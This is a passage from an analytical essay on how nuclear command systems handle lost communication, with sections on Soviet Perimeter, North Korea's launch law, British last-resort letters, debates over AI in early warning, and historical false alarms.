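O'Brien denied that the threat had changed much. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary ballistic missile, but it is slower over a long flight, so the President would have more time to move or give orders. The nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon can threaten ports, but not a command base in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast are a danger to Washington, but they have been for decades. Some American missile submarines are always at sea, where a surprise attack on the mainland would not destroy them.

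Michael Horowitz told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a country sure it can retaliate after being hit can tolerate losing some minutes of warning. Lowther and McGiffin answered that a second strike means a first has already landed, with many Americans dead, the leadership possibly gone and the command system damaged.

O'Brien and Horowitz have the stronger argument on whether the weapons would survive, but they don't answer Steinbruner. Under a strict hold default, a submarine that has survived still has to wait for an order, and keeping the fleet at sea doesn't guarantee that the order will arrive. O'Brien half acknowledges this when he suggests sending submarines out with a "Letter of Last Resort", written instructions for a captain whose government has disappeared. That would solve the problem, but a captain with such a letter is no longer under a strict hold default.

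Other objections were about the machine. Horowitz noted that no country has ever fought a nuclear missile war, so an algorithm for early warning would have to learn entirely from simulated data. He also warned of automation bias. The Bulletin described a study of pilots who said they would never believe an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In the simulator they believed it without any, and afterwards they told the experimenters that there had been other evidence.

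Lowther replied that critics expected AI to be perfect while excusing people, who make mistakes from stress, bias and groupthink. He did not expect AI's 2019 limits to last, and many haven't, but the lack of real data on nuclear war remains. He also argued that layers of safeguards, not perfect individuals, had prevented nuclear mistakes, and that an AI system would need layers too. This is sensible, but layers take time because each check has to finish before the next one can catch its errors, and the whole case for automation was that a President may have only six minutes.

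O'Brien's last objection would apply even to a perfect machine. He quoted a rule from a 1970s IBM training document that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. Governments have moved toward his position. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing a nuclear launch (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). The American defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Neither measure addresses blocked orders, and requiring a human decision makes it more important that the person who decides survives and can send orders.

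### Does automation make a nuclear threat more believable?

A launch default protects a government from decapitation only if the enemy believes in it. The best experimental evidence on whether people believe automated nuclear threats comes from *Delegating Destruction* (2026), by Joshua Schwartz and the same Horowitz who criticized the American proposal. Both think such systems are extremely dangerous, but they wanted to know whether a leader might be tempted to build one anyway.

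All the participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2030. In it, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. In one version, Putin himself would decide whether to carry out the threat. In the other, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the second they also confirmed that the automated system was switched on.

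The first two studies used members of the British public, each of whom read one version. The second study dropped the sentences stating that Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because Schwartz and Horowitz thought these might exaggerate the contrast. The third used members of parliament (MPs), who each read both versions in random order because so few MPs were available.

| Sample | Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | Willingness to cross the line |
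|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 12 percentage points higher for the automated threat | Lower for the automated threat: 20% strongly opposed crossing, against 10.9% for the human-controlled threat |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher for the automated threat | Lower, but not by a statistically significant amount |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | Almost the same: 39.1% automated, 38.5% human-controlled | About 9 percentage points lower for the automated threat |

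The results are inconsistent across samples. Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to make people back down by making the threat more believable. Only the first sample showed both effects clearly. The second group of citizens found the automated threat more believable but were not measurably more willing to give in. The MPs were more willing to give in but did not find the threat more believable. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* reports the two effects together when it introduces the findings, which makes the evidence look more consistent than it is.

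Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' responses. Perhaps the MPs made the same best guess about both threats but felt less sure of it when a computer was in charge, and backed away from the worst outcome. Or perhaps they thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters if they could blame an unprecedented machine. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. The effect and the sample are also small, since nine points among 117 MPs is a net shift of about ten people.

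The earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop*, also included a vague threat that didn't mention nuclear weapons. Changing this to an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control raised the MPs' opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Automating the threat added another 0.18 points, about half as much.

Members of the public also thought an automated system was much more likely to fire by mistake, by over 13 percentage points in the first study, while the MPs saw no significant difference. A leader trying to frighten an opponent might welcome the public's reaction. Automation didn't persuade everyone even in the first sample, where between 42% and 47% of people still supported crossing Putin's line.

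All of this concerns coercion, the use of threats to get one's way in a dispute. None of the studies tested retaliation after decapitation, and silence triggered nothing in the scenario. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that some leaders without secure retaliatory forces might hope automation would deter an attack on their command, but only as an idea for future research.

Applying these results to decapitation would be risky, because automation serves a different purpose there. In the Estonian crisis, Putin is able to launch, but NATO doubts he would be *willing* to start a nuclear war over Estonia. A machine that launches regardless of the consequences addresses that doubt. An enemy planning decapitation is counting on nobody being *able* to give the order. An automated system might well deter such an enemy, but it would do so because it still works without its leaders, and the experiments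 never varied that ability. They also had Western intelligence confirm the system's existence, which removed the difficulty of proving that a secret system is real.

### North Korea's law and constitution

North Korea is closer to the situation Steinbruner described than any experiment. Kim Jong Un alone controls its nuclear weapons, and South Korea has published concepts, known as "Kill Chain" and "Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation", for precision strikes on the North's missile launchers and decision-making bodies. Two North Korean documents address what happens if such a strike succeeds, and press reports have often treated them as one.

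The older one is a law on nuclear policy that North Korea enacted on 8 September 2022. It keeps the nuclear forces under Kim's "monolithic command", in the translation quoted by TASS. But if an enemy attack puts the command and control system "in danger", the law requires the forces to strike "automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance", according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. The targets include the place the provocation started from and the enemy's command, according to the longer quotation in We Are the Mighty.

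This condition is much broader than that of a launch default, which takes effect only when the link fails. Here, danger to command is enough. Read literally, the clause would require a strike even while Kim was alive, in contact with his forces and opposed to using nuclear weapons.

In another respect the clause is narrower than a launch default, since it requires an attack. A cable failure in peacetime wouldn't qualify. But officers who lost contact with Pyongyang during a war would have to judge whether an attack was the cause, and the clause sets no threshold for how much danger the attack must create. The attack doesn't have to be nuclear, either. A separate provision permits nuclear use after a "nuclear or non-nuclear attack" on the leadership or the nuclear command organization, as SpaceWar reported, and CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* shows that this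 includes imminent attacks. A conventional raid on a radio station that served both ordinary and nuclear units might be enough.

Chad O'Carroll, founder of the news site NK News, suggested in *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes* that the vagueness was meant to make American and South Korean planners hesitate over a much wider range of actions than before.

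The quoted clause doesn't describe a machine, though "automatically" suggests one. A plan decided in advance could just as well be a set of orders that officers carry out without asking again, which would make the clause a form of predelegation with a very loose condition.

The second document is the revised constitution, which North Korea's parliament adopted on 23 March 2026. South Korea released a text in May, and North Korea put its own online in November. Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*, found that North Korea's text confirmed the earlier reports. Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, who is Kim, and says he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organization. The article doesn't mention automatic launch or any event that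 would trigger one.

Some coverage in May got this wrong. ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* (2026) reported that, under the amended constitution, missiles would launch automatically if a foreign attack killed or incapacitated Kim. The automatic clause it described is in the nuclear policy law and had been public since 2022. The story also presented the change as a response to the attacks on Iran's leaders, but the clause predates those attacks by years. Newsfirst's *North Korea Grants Kim Command Over Nuclear Forces* (2026) correctly reported that the constitution gives Kim command and the authority to delegate it.

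Merging the two provisions misrepresents both. It makes the constitution seem to provide for automatic launch, when Article 89 only lets one person pass authority to others. It also makes the 2022 clause seem to apply only if Kim is dead or disabled, when its scope is wider.

Specialists disagree about how much Article 89 changed. *Quick Take*, from 38 North, a website that analyzes North Korea, considers it "highly probable" that the article changed nothing. On this reading, North Korea had planned for years to devolve launch authority in a war or after a decapitation strike, and had already written this into the 2022 law. The constitution made the plan public, as a message to its own people and its enemies.

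The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) says the article adopts a new delegation model and is North Korea's first mention of delegation in its nuclear command structure. It links the change to the spread of North Korean weapons across more kinds of launcher. Mobile units that hide in remote areas are harder to destroy but easier to cut off, and without authority of their own they might take no part in the war. The institute's commentary says the chairman "should" delegate, but the translation it prints says "may". 38 North also reads the article as giving Kim an option, which is a much weaker commitment than a duty.

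38 North has the better argument about practice. A law that requires an immediate strike when command is in danger would have no effect unless someone besides Kim already had instructions to carry it out. The institute is right that the explicit language of delegation is new, and that scattered launchers give Kim a reason to delegate more than he used to. But the institute concedes that it is unclear whether he is willing to.

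Article 89 also doesn't specify when Kim would delegate. If he means to wait for a crisis, a surprise attack could kill him first, and the order would be blocked unless the 2022 clause took effect. If he has already delegated, officers hold a power in peacetime that he has otherwise kept for himself. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) described this as a balancing act between the arsenal's deterrent value and a highly personal system of rule.

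The two documents make killing Kim a much less promising way for South Korea and the United States to prevent a nuclear strike. The institute fears that this could embolden him to attempt more provocations. The 2022 clause is also so broad that nobody outside North Korea knows how small an attack on its command system would count as putting it in danger. That is a problem for both sides in a conventional war, because an enemy that had decided to fight would have a reason to attack the launchers at once, before any officer could decide that the system was in danger.

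## The case for letting silence transfer authority instead of firing weapons

A force that stops receiving orders can pass the decision to someone else instead of launching or holding by default. Britain does this with its submarine captains, and Kim Jong Un may have done it with his officers. Supporters of this arrangement find the choice between a launch default and a hold default too coarse. They would make silence one of several conditions, and meeting all of them would only change who decides whether to launch.

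Transferring authority when command falls silent corrects, in principle, the main fault of each default. If the commanders are alive but cut off, whoever inherits the decision can decline to fire, which a timer can't do. If the commanders are dead, that person can order retaliation, so killing them doesn't block the order. In practice, a lot depends on who inherits the decision and what they can find out before making it. The Soviet Union built the most elaborate known version, Perimeter.

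### Perimeter, step by step

Soviet leaders began to fear decapitation in the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe, according to the journalist David Hoffman in a Daily Kos (2009) interview about his history of the system. They had reason to worry. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book, notes that Moscow had centralized launch decisions so heavily that an attack on the top leaders and the central command post might have prevented any retaliation.

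Perimeter could do nothing until it received an order from above. Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet missiles were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. The leadership first had to send a *preliminary command*, which connected the channels that would carry a launch order and authorized a reserve command post to issue that order itself under certain conditions. Blair (1993) gives a slightly different account in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, in which the General Staff, the military's top command body, sends a "fail deadly" message containing part of the codes for unlocking the missiles.

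The reserve post then needed sensor evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and had to establish that the leaders were out of contact. Published accounts differ on whose silence counted. The 2001 chapter mentions only the supreme commander, Blair mentions the General Staff, and Podvig's later paper says that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post had to be lost. The difference matters because an enemy or an accident can cut off one man much more easily than a whole headquarters. Horowitz and colleagues also describe a waiting period of between 15 minutes and an hour, during which an order to halt would stop the process.

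If no such order came, authority passed to a small crew underground. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* quotes an interview in which Hoffman described the crew as three duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker. They would have to decide whether to launch the command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads.

According to the 2001 chapter, the rockets would fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and the codes. Missiles in silos could then launch without their crews doing anything. American intelligence watched a test of such a launch on 13 November 1984. Blair reports that a command rocket took off from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, and relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. The test showed that a command rocket could launch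 a missile without the missile's crew, but the Americans could not learn from it whether a person or a machine would launch the command rocket in a war.

### How automatic was it?

From interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, Blair concluded that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automated. If he was right, the crew had no decisions to make.

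The version in which the crew decides relies heavily on Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces. Podvig cites Yarynich's book for the conditions at the reserve post. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, whose article Horowitz and colleagues use, spoke with him at length, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. The 2001 chapter draws on both Yarynich's and Blair's writings. These accounts agree partly because they share an informant.

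Other Soviet insiders gave conflicting answers to John Hines, an American researcher who interviewed them for the Pentagon in the early 1990s (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*). General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Rocket Forces, told him in December 1992 that a system was in place that would launch all the remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button, even if every leader was dead. A combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger it. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines that he and his staff had designed such a trigger, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

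Korobushin affirmed that the automatic trigger existed, but another witness said Korobushin had helped to stop it. He may have been describing a design as if it were a deployed system. He may also have wanted to impress his visitor, since he brought up the system to explain why an American plan for selective nuclear strikes would have been "futile".

General Andrian Danilevich, who wrote strategy for the General Staff, seemed at first to support Korobushin. He described rockets that would launch after a massive nuclear strike and automatically signal the surviving missiles to fire. But when Hines asked him about automatic retaliation with the leadership dead, he said the idea was too dangerous, because it could cause an accidental war, and that nobody had put it into practice. His two answers are consistent if the Soviet Union automated the relay of an order but not the decision to send it.

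The account of Vitaly Katayev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on weapons, is harder to reconcile with the others. He told Hines that the command rockets could be launched in two ways. The center could order the launch, or a decision maker there could release a block, after which sensors near each rocket could launch it without further orders. He mentioned neither a crew nor a check on communications. Hines asked whether the missiles were operational, and Katayev, who was well placed to know, said that the system was "definitely" operational by the early 1980s. His answer doesn't establish that the automatic trigger was operational.

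Documents are stronger evidence here than memories. Podvig reports Soviet papers from the 1980s that discuss switching on an automatic mode in a "threatening period" and notifying the adversary. The same papers show that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the system never operated this way. According to the 2001 chapter, the objection was that nobody might be able to stop the process once it had begun. The sensors therefore probably could not launch the rockets unless people acted, but Podvig says that nobody outside the system knows how free those people were to refuse.

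Perimeter still exists in some form. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces confirmed in 2011 that it was on combat duty, although Thompson had told ABC News in 2009 that it was on lower alert than in the Cold War. Viktor Yesin, a retired Rocket Forces general, has since said that it is functioning and that Russia has improved it, but Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* found it unclear what he meant by either claim. Ryabikhin mentions unconfirmed reports that artificial intelligence software runs its central component, but it is uncertain how automatic Perimeter is today.

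### Time for frightened leaders

Yarynich's main argument for Perimeter was that it made Soviet leaders less dangerous in a crisis. According to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, he and another Russian specialist, Alexander Zheleznyakov, told Thompson that its builders had never meant it as a doomsday machine. Zheleznyakov said the aim was to "cool down" hotheads who might otherwise launch too early. Thompson, in *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, also quotes Yarynich praising the system for taking "unique responsibility" away from senior politicians and officers.

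Suppose radar reports incoming missiles and the General Secretary has a few minutes to decide what to do. With Perimeter, he can send the preliminary command and wait. If the warning is false, nothing explodes and he cancels the command. If the warning is real, the explosions confirm it, and either he or the bunker crew can respond.

By waiting, the Soviet Union would have lost most of its land-based launchers, but perhaps not its ability to retaliate. Podvig cites an estimate in a Soviet document that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A leader who believed those figures had little reason to launch quickly.

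Surikov told Hines that the truly knowledgeable military and civilian leaders preferred to strike first in a crisis, because they doubted that Soviet communications and missiles could survive an attack and respond effectively. Korobushin described a force that had prepared to launch before the enemy's warheads landed. Radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, and an order would take 13 seconds to get from Moscow to every launch site. Podvig disagrees with both men and argues that Soviet procedures relied on waiting for explosions, because the range of the country's radars was too short to make launching on warning sensible.

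Perimeter can calm only a leader who trusts it, and there is no public record of a Soviet leader holding back in a crisis because of it. Yarynich's account is evidence of the designers' intentions, but he had a natural interest in presenting them well. The logic is still sound and is the best argument for this kind of design. But confidence in retaliation might also tempt a leader to take more risks before a crisis gets that far. Russia's published doctrine has moved away from waiting. Since 2020 it has listed reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies as a possible ground for nuclear use.

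### What silence can do at each gate

Perimeter is far harder to set off by jamming than a plain launch default. The table follows the version with a human crew.

| Gate | What induced silence could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Activation by the leaders | Keep the gate shut, if it cuts them off before they send the preliminary command | Open the gate, unless it frightens them into activating the system |
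| Nuclear explosions on home territory | Nothing | Produce the shock, light and radiation of an explosion |
| Loss of contact | Open the gate, if every monitored channel fails for long enough | Show whether the leaders are dead |
| The crew's decision | Deprive the crew of outside information | Make the choice for them |
| Command rockets | Little, since the rockets replace the ordinary links | Stop the launch order, unless the attacker also blocks the rockets' own broadcast |

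An enemy that only cuts communications meets just one of the conditions for transferring launch authority, so no weapons fire. This largely solves the problem of entanglement in a conventional war. An attack on satellites that serve both conventional and nuclear forces might falsely indicate that the leaders were gone, but the crew would not receive the authority to launch without a nuclear explosion.

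The same strictness helps an attacker who wants to prevent retaliation. If the leaders died before activating Perimeter, it would remain off and Soviet forces would hold by default. Perimeter protected the Soviet leadership against the threat that worried it in the late 1970s, a nuclear strike that followed at least some warning. It offered much less protection against a surprise attack, or against a non-nuclear attack, which would not produce the nuclear explosions the system had to detect.

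Leaders could close the first gap by activating the system early. Podvig thinks the threshold for sending the preliminary command was not very high, since it isn't an order to fire. But each time leaders activate the system as a precaution, they give up one of the gates that guard against a mistake.

### When the gates open together

Hines asked Korobushin whether an earthquake might set the system off. Korobushin answered that it was switched off and would be activated only in a crisis. That is reassuring about earthquakes, which occur independently of crises, but less so about war, because a crisis that prompts leaders to activate the system also makes explosions and broken communications more likely.

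A crisis can also last a long time. Katayev, who sat in on Korobushin's interview, said his department had regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and had kept someone on duty every night. Nobody has said that Perimeter was switched on during those years. Still, switching it on "only in a crisis" is a loose restriction if officials can believe they have been in one for years.

The most dangerous case is a limited nuclear war, which both sides rehearsed. Danilevich said that Soviet exercises after 1980 usually began with conventional fighting and moved on to limited nuclear use, with three to a hundred warheads. Korobushin believed that American exercises in the mid-1980s included three to five nuclear strikes on Soviet territory to show resolve. If a few such warheads fell during a war in which Soviet leaders had already activated the system, its sensors would correctly detect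 nuclear explosions. If the explosions disrupted radio links, or conventional raids had already cut them, the equipment would also correctly register a loss of contact.

Every gate would then be open even though no sensor had made an error and the leaders were alive, perhaps trying to keep the war limited. Podvig notes that they might have chosen not to answer a single detonation. The bunker crew could not learn of that choice, and the command rockets would transmit launch orders to all the missiles that could still fly. Because one event can open two gates, multiplying the gates' separate error rates would understate the chance of disaster.

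Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted the risk of an unauthorized launch to be comparable to that of a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. But in this example the crew launches with authority, which its leaders granted in advance and would now refuse.

### Three officers and a console

At that point only the crew's judgment is left. The best-known evidence in its favor is the false alarm of September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought the attack was about as likely to be real as not, and he reported a malfunction. A machine following the same rules would have passed on the warning.

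Petrov had advantages that the bunker crew would lack. He could look for visual confirmation and telephone a higher command center, his country was at peace, and he knew that other people would examine the warning after him. The bunker officers would know that the system had been activated, that weapons had gone off, and that Moscow didn't answer. Each of these facts would favor a launch, which the officers would have been chosen and trained to carry out.

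American air defense crews did the opposite of what Petrov did, in far easier conditions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile operators shot down two friendly aircraft because they believed incorrect signals from their automated radar. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the operators had the final decision on firing both times. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". A person at the end of an automated chain may therefore add less judgment than its designers intended, particularly if that person can't reach anyone outside the chain.

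Horowitz and colleagues suggest a modest improvement, which is to show operators what the sensors measured and let them interpret it. Petrov's console displayed the words "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellites had measured only a flash. With the same change, a bunker crew could see which channels had failed, when they had failed and where the explosions were, instead of a light that meant "leadership lost". The officers would need more time to work out what had happened, which they might not have.

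Crews can also fail by refusing to launch. Three officers might decide that killing millions of people would be pointless after their own country was gone. An enemy couldn't count on this, so the design still deters. But a state that wants retaliation to be certain has a reason to leave its crew as little choice as possible, which brings the system closer to a launch default.

### Letters, standing orders and votes

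Britain transfers authority by letter. On taking office, each prime minister handwrites identical letters to the captains of the four missile submarines. A captain opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government, and one test is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The instructions may be to retaliate, hold fire, join an ally or use his own judgment. They are secret, and officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

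Jamming is an unpromising way to make a British submarine launch, because the captain listens for ordinary signs of national life as well as naval messages, and a hidden submarine can keep listening for days. A Soviet crew might have had an hour or less, with warheads landing on the silos. The prime minister's letter may also forbid retaliation. The letter's weakness is that the prime minister wrote it without knowing anything about the war in which the captain would read it, and a captain who is sure that Britain has been destroyed may still not know who did it.

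The United States relied on predelegation. Blair called this the American counterpart of the Soviet doomsday machine, with less gadgetry and "more distribution of launching authority". President Eisenhower approved advance authority for certain commanders to use nuclear weapons in 1957, and in 1959 he approved detailed instructions for emergencies that left no time for a presidential decision. Iran's Revolutionary Guards later organized their provincial commands on a similar principle, though without nuclear weapons.

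On 30 January 1961, ten days after the inauguration, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy that these arrangements could let a subordinate commander start a nuclear war on his own initiative. This could happen if the commander faced a substantial Russian military action and a communications failure at either end of the line kept him from reaching the President.

Bundy's conditions were looser than Perimeter's because he wrote of military action, which need not be nuclear. A conventional clash and a dead telephone line might have satisfied them. Blair later described the American conditions as loss of contact together with signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, much closer to the Soviet rule. But predelegation still lacked two of Perimeter's protections. It was a standing authority that nobody had to activate in a crisis, and it belonged to several commanders,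 any one of whom could lose contact with Washington while the others still had it. Blair thought in 1993 that it "presumably" remained in effect, but Acton says the United States has since given it up.

The United States handles silence more cautiously with its land-based missiles. The crews who control the Minuteman missiles must answer a prompt every six hours. If neither they nor any other control center answers within ten minutes, the missiles begin to listen for a launch command from an aircraft. The War Zone explains that this bypasses a dead or disabled crew but doesn't fire anything, because the aircraft still has to send a valid code. Silence only changes who may deliver an order, and somebody with authority must still give one. This is the safest form of transfer, but it doesn't help a country whose President and successors are all dead or out of reach.

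Minuteman crews also vote on launches. According to published descriptions, five control centers share each squadron of 50 missiles, and a launch normally needs votes from two of them. A single vote starts a delay. If no other crew sends a command to inhibit the launch before the delay ends, that one vote is enough to launch.

This is a veto rule on a small scale, and it makes sense because an attack might leave only one crew alive to carry out the President's order. But the missiles respond the same way whether the other four crews are dead, cut off or in agreement. An attacker who isolated those crews would take away their power to stop a remaining crew that had gone rogue or been deceived. That alone would not produce a launch, because the remaining crew would still need codes from higher command.

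### Pledges to leave command systems alone

All these arrangements would be safer if silence were rarer, and some specialists want governments to promise not to cause it. Acton has recommended that states restrain their cyber operations against nuclear command systems and agree on rules of behavior. A pledge could also cover jamming, attacks on communications satellites and strikes on command posts.

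Parts of this have precedents. In a 1971 agreement on preventing accidental war, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other about signs of interference with their missile warning systems or related communications, if these signs could create a risk of nuclear war. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned interference with the satellites and other means that each side used to verify compliance. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January.

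States can list the reactors they want protected because reactors are large and hard to hide. A list of command bunkers, relay stations and backup frequencies would tell the other side what to attack if the pledge failed. Without a list, a state could honestly claim that it hadn't known a satellite or cable carried nuclear orders. Entanglement makes a pledge even harder to agree on, because a promise to spare every satellite shared by nuclear and conventional forces would also protect the enemy's conventional forces, and few generals would accept that in a war they might lose.

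Verification is hardest in cyberspace. Neither side will open its nuclear networks to inspectors or show them its hacking tools. If a state discovers foreign code in its command system, it may not be able to tell who put it there, or whether it was meant for spying or for preparing an attack. Spying might not break the pledge, but the access it provides can often be used later for sabotage. A state could also comply for years and then break the pledge within minutes at the start of a war, when the other side was activating its backup systems and most needed its communications.

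Even an unverifiable pledge could give lawyers and civilian officials a reason to remove nuclear links from target lists in peacetime, when planners make most of the choices that lead to accidental entanglement. It would do little to prevent deliberate decapitation. A government that plans to stop a nuclear attack by killing the people who would order it, as South Korea's published concepts imply, could not sign in good faith without abandoning that plan.

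## Can a commander tell faked silence from a real attack?

A launch default, or a design like Perimeter, makes sense only if somebody can work out why command has gone quiet. Its critics doubt that anyone can, and this is the first point on which the two sides disagree. Past incidents settle some of the dispute, because nuclear forces have several times lost contact with their commanders, sensors or weapons. In the best-documented cases, the commanders were alive and nobody had attacked. These cases are useful for understanding how people mistake a fault for an attack, but they can't show how reliably anyone would recognize a real attack, since no nuclear-armed government has ever lost its command to an enemy.

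### Four minutes in November 1961

By the autumn of 1961, the American Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) had two radar stations watching for Soviet missiles over the Arctic, one at Thule in Greenland and one at Clear in Alaska. Their data went first to the air defense headquarters at Colorado Springs, which passed them on to the Strategic Air Command (SAC) near Omaha. According to Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, the Air Force had turned down a plan to send the data straight from the radars to SAC.

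*4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways* (Fryklund, 1962), published in the Washington Star the spring after the incident, describes a false alarm at SAC. At about five o'clock one morning, lights on a board indicated that something was wrong with BMEWS. Officers tried to call Colorado Springs and found those lines dead too. They could think of only two explanations, an attack or a breakdown, and neither seemed likely. The Berlin crisis was at its height, but intelligence had seen no Soviet preparations for a strike. But SAC had duplicate and even multiple circuits, which in theory could not all fail at once, and destroying the radars would have been a logical first move for an attacker. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, ordered every bomber on alert to taxi to the runway and be ready to take off.

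Contact returned after just over four minutes, and the radars were unharmed. SAC let the bombers keep moving as a precaution, and half of its bomber force was ready 12½ minutes after Power's order.

The backup lines all ran through one point, where the failure occurred. The engineers had been more careful with the lines out of Thule. Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964* describes two separate routes, one by undersea cable to Newfoundland and the other by radio bounced off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and on to Labrador. The radio route had been fully working for only about ten weeks. But both routes ended at Colorado Springs, so neither helped SAC when it lost contact with Colorado Springs.

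The redundancy also made the breakdown look more like an attack. Losing a headquarters' only telephone line wouldn't suggest war, but when many supposedly independent lines fail at once, an enemy is the natural suspect. SAC's officers reasoned sensibly, but they were wrong to believe that their lines couldn't all fail together.

The exact cause is still disputed. The Pentagon kept it secret, and Fryklund could report only that it was a design mistake. The blog Disaster-Wise (2014), which dates the failure to 24 November, attributes it to a telephone technician's error at a microwave relay on Black Forest Road, near Colorado Springs. A list of nuclear close calls from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation attributes it to an overheated motor at a Colorado relay station. The accounts also differ on how SAC learned there was no attack. In Fryklund's version, the lines came back. In Disaster-Wise,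 SAC checked by short-wave radio. In the foundation's list, SAC called a B-52 bomber near Thule, whose crew contacted the radar station and reported no attack. All of this could have happened within a few minutes, but Fryklund's account, the earliest, mentions no bomber. Retellings in which SAC lost contact with three radar stations are wrong, because Ray's history shows that the third, at Fylingdales in England, opened only in 1963.

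Power's order could not have started a war by itself. If the bombers had taken off, the fail-safe rule would have turned them back, and Fryklund wrote that SAC and civilian leaders would have had at least two hours to check the alarm. Under a launch default with a half-hour timer, a four-minute fault would not have triggered a launch either. The case is evidence against short timers and against assuming that multiple lines are independent.

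### A submarine under the destroyers

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers cornered the Soviet submarine B-59 in the western Atlantic. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had to come near the surface to receive Moscow's radio broadcasts, but the hunt kept it down, and by most accounts it had been out of contact for days. The destroyers dropped practice depth charges and grenades to signal it to surface. Washington had described these signals to Moscow, but apparently the crew was never told.

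Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, said decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, concluded that war might already have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Orlov said the other senior officers, among them Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, calmed Savitsky down and the boat surfaced. Arkhipov placed the dangerous moment later, on the surface, when American aircraft flew low over the submarine, firing their guns, and Savitsky took this for an attack. Other Soviet submariners doubted that Savitsky ever came close to firing the torpedo. Firing it officially required Moscow's permission, but the submariners disagreed about their orders, and some remembered looser spoken instructions.

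Whichever version is right, the crew had two signs of war, the lost radio contact and the explosions around the hull. Each seemed to confirm the other, but the same destroyers had caused both. Surfacing ended the confusion because the officers could then see that the ships around them were signaling and not trying to sink the submarine.

B-59 was formally under a hold default, but nothing physically prevented the crew from breaking it. A hold default that depends on obedience is weakest when the people who must obey it have been hot, exhausted and out of contact for days.

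### Fifty missiles drop off the screen

The Wyoming failure of 23 October 2010 cut the link between the crews and their missiles, not the link between the crews and their commanders. The underground control centers query each missile in a fixed order. According to press accounts at the time, one center began sending its queries out of turn, error messages spread through the squadron, and the crews took the centers off line to stop the errors. That left 50 Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the American land-based force, out of contact for most of an hour, until the crews restarted the centers. The Air Force traced the fault to the badly installed circuit card.

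Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later wrote that the crews could not tell during that hour whether a hacker had cut the links or even whether the missiles were counting down to launch, and that the worry reached the White House. But the country was at peace, the rest of the command system was working, and people could drive out to the silos and look. The missiles also needed a valid code to launch. If each had been set to launch after half an hour without contact from its crew, all 50 would have been fired because of a problem with a circuit card.

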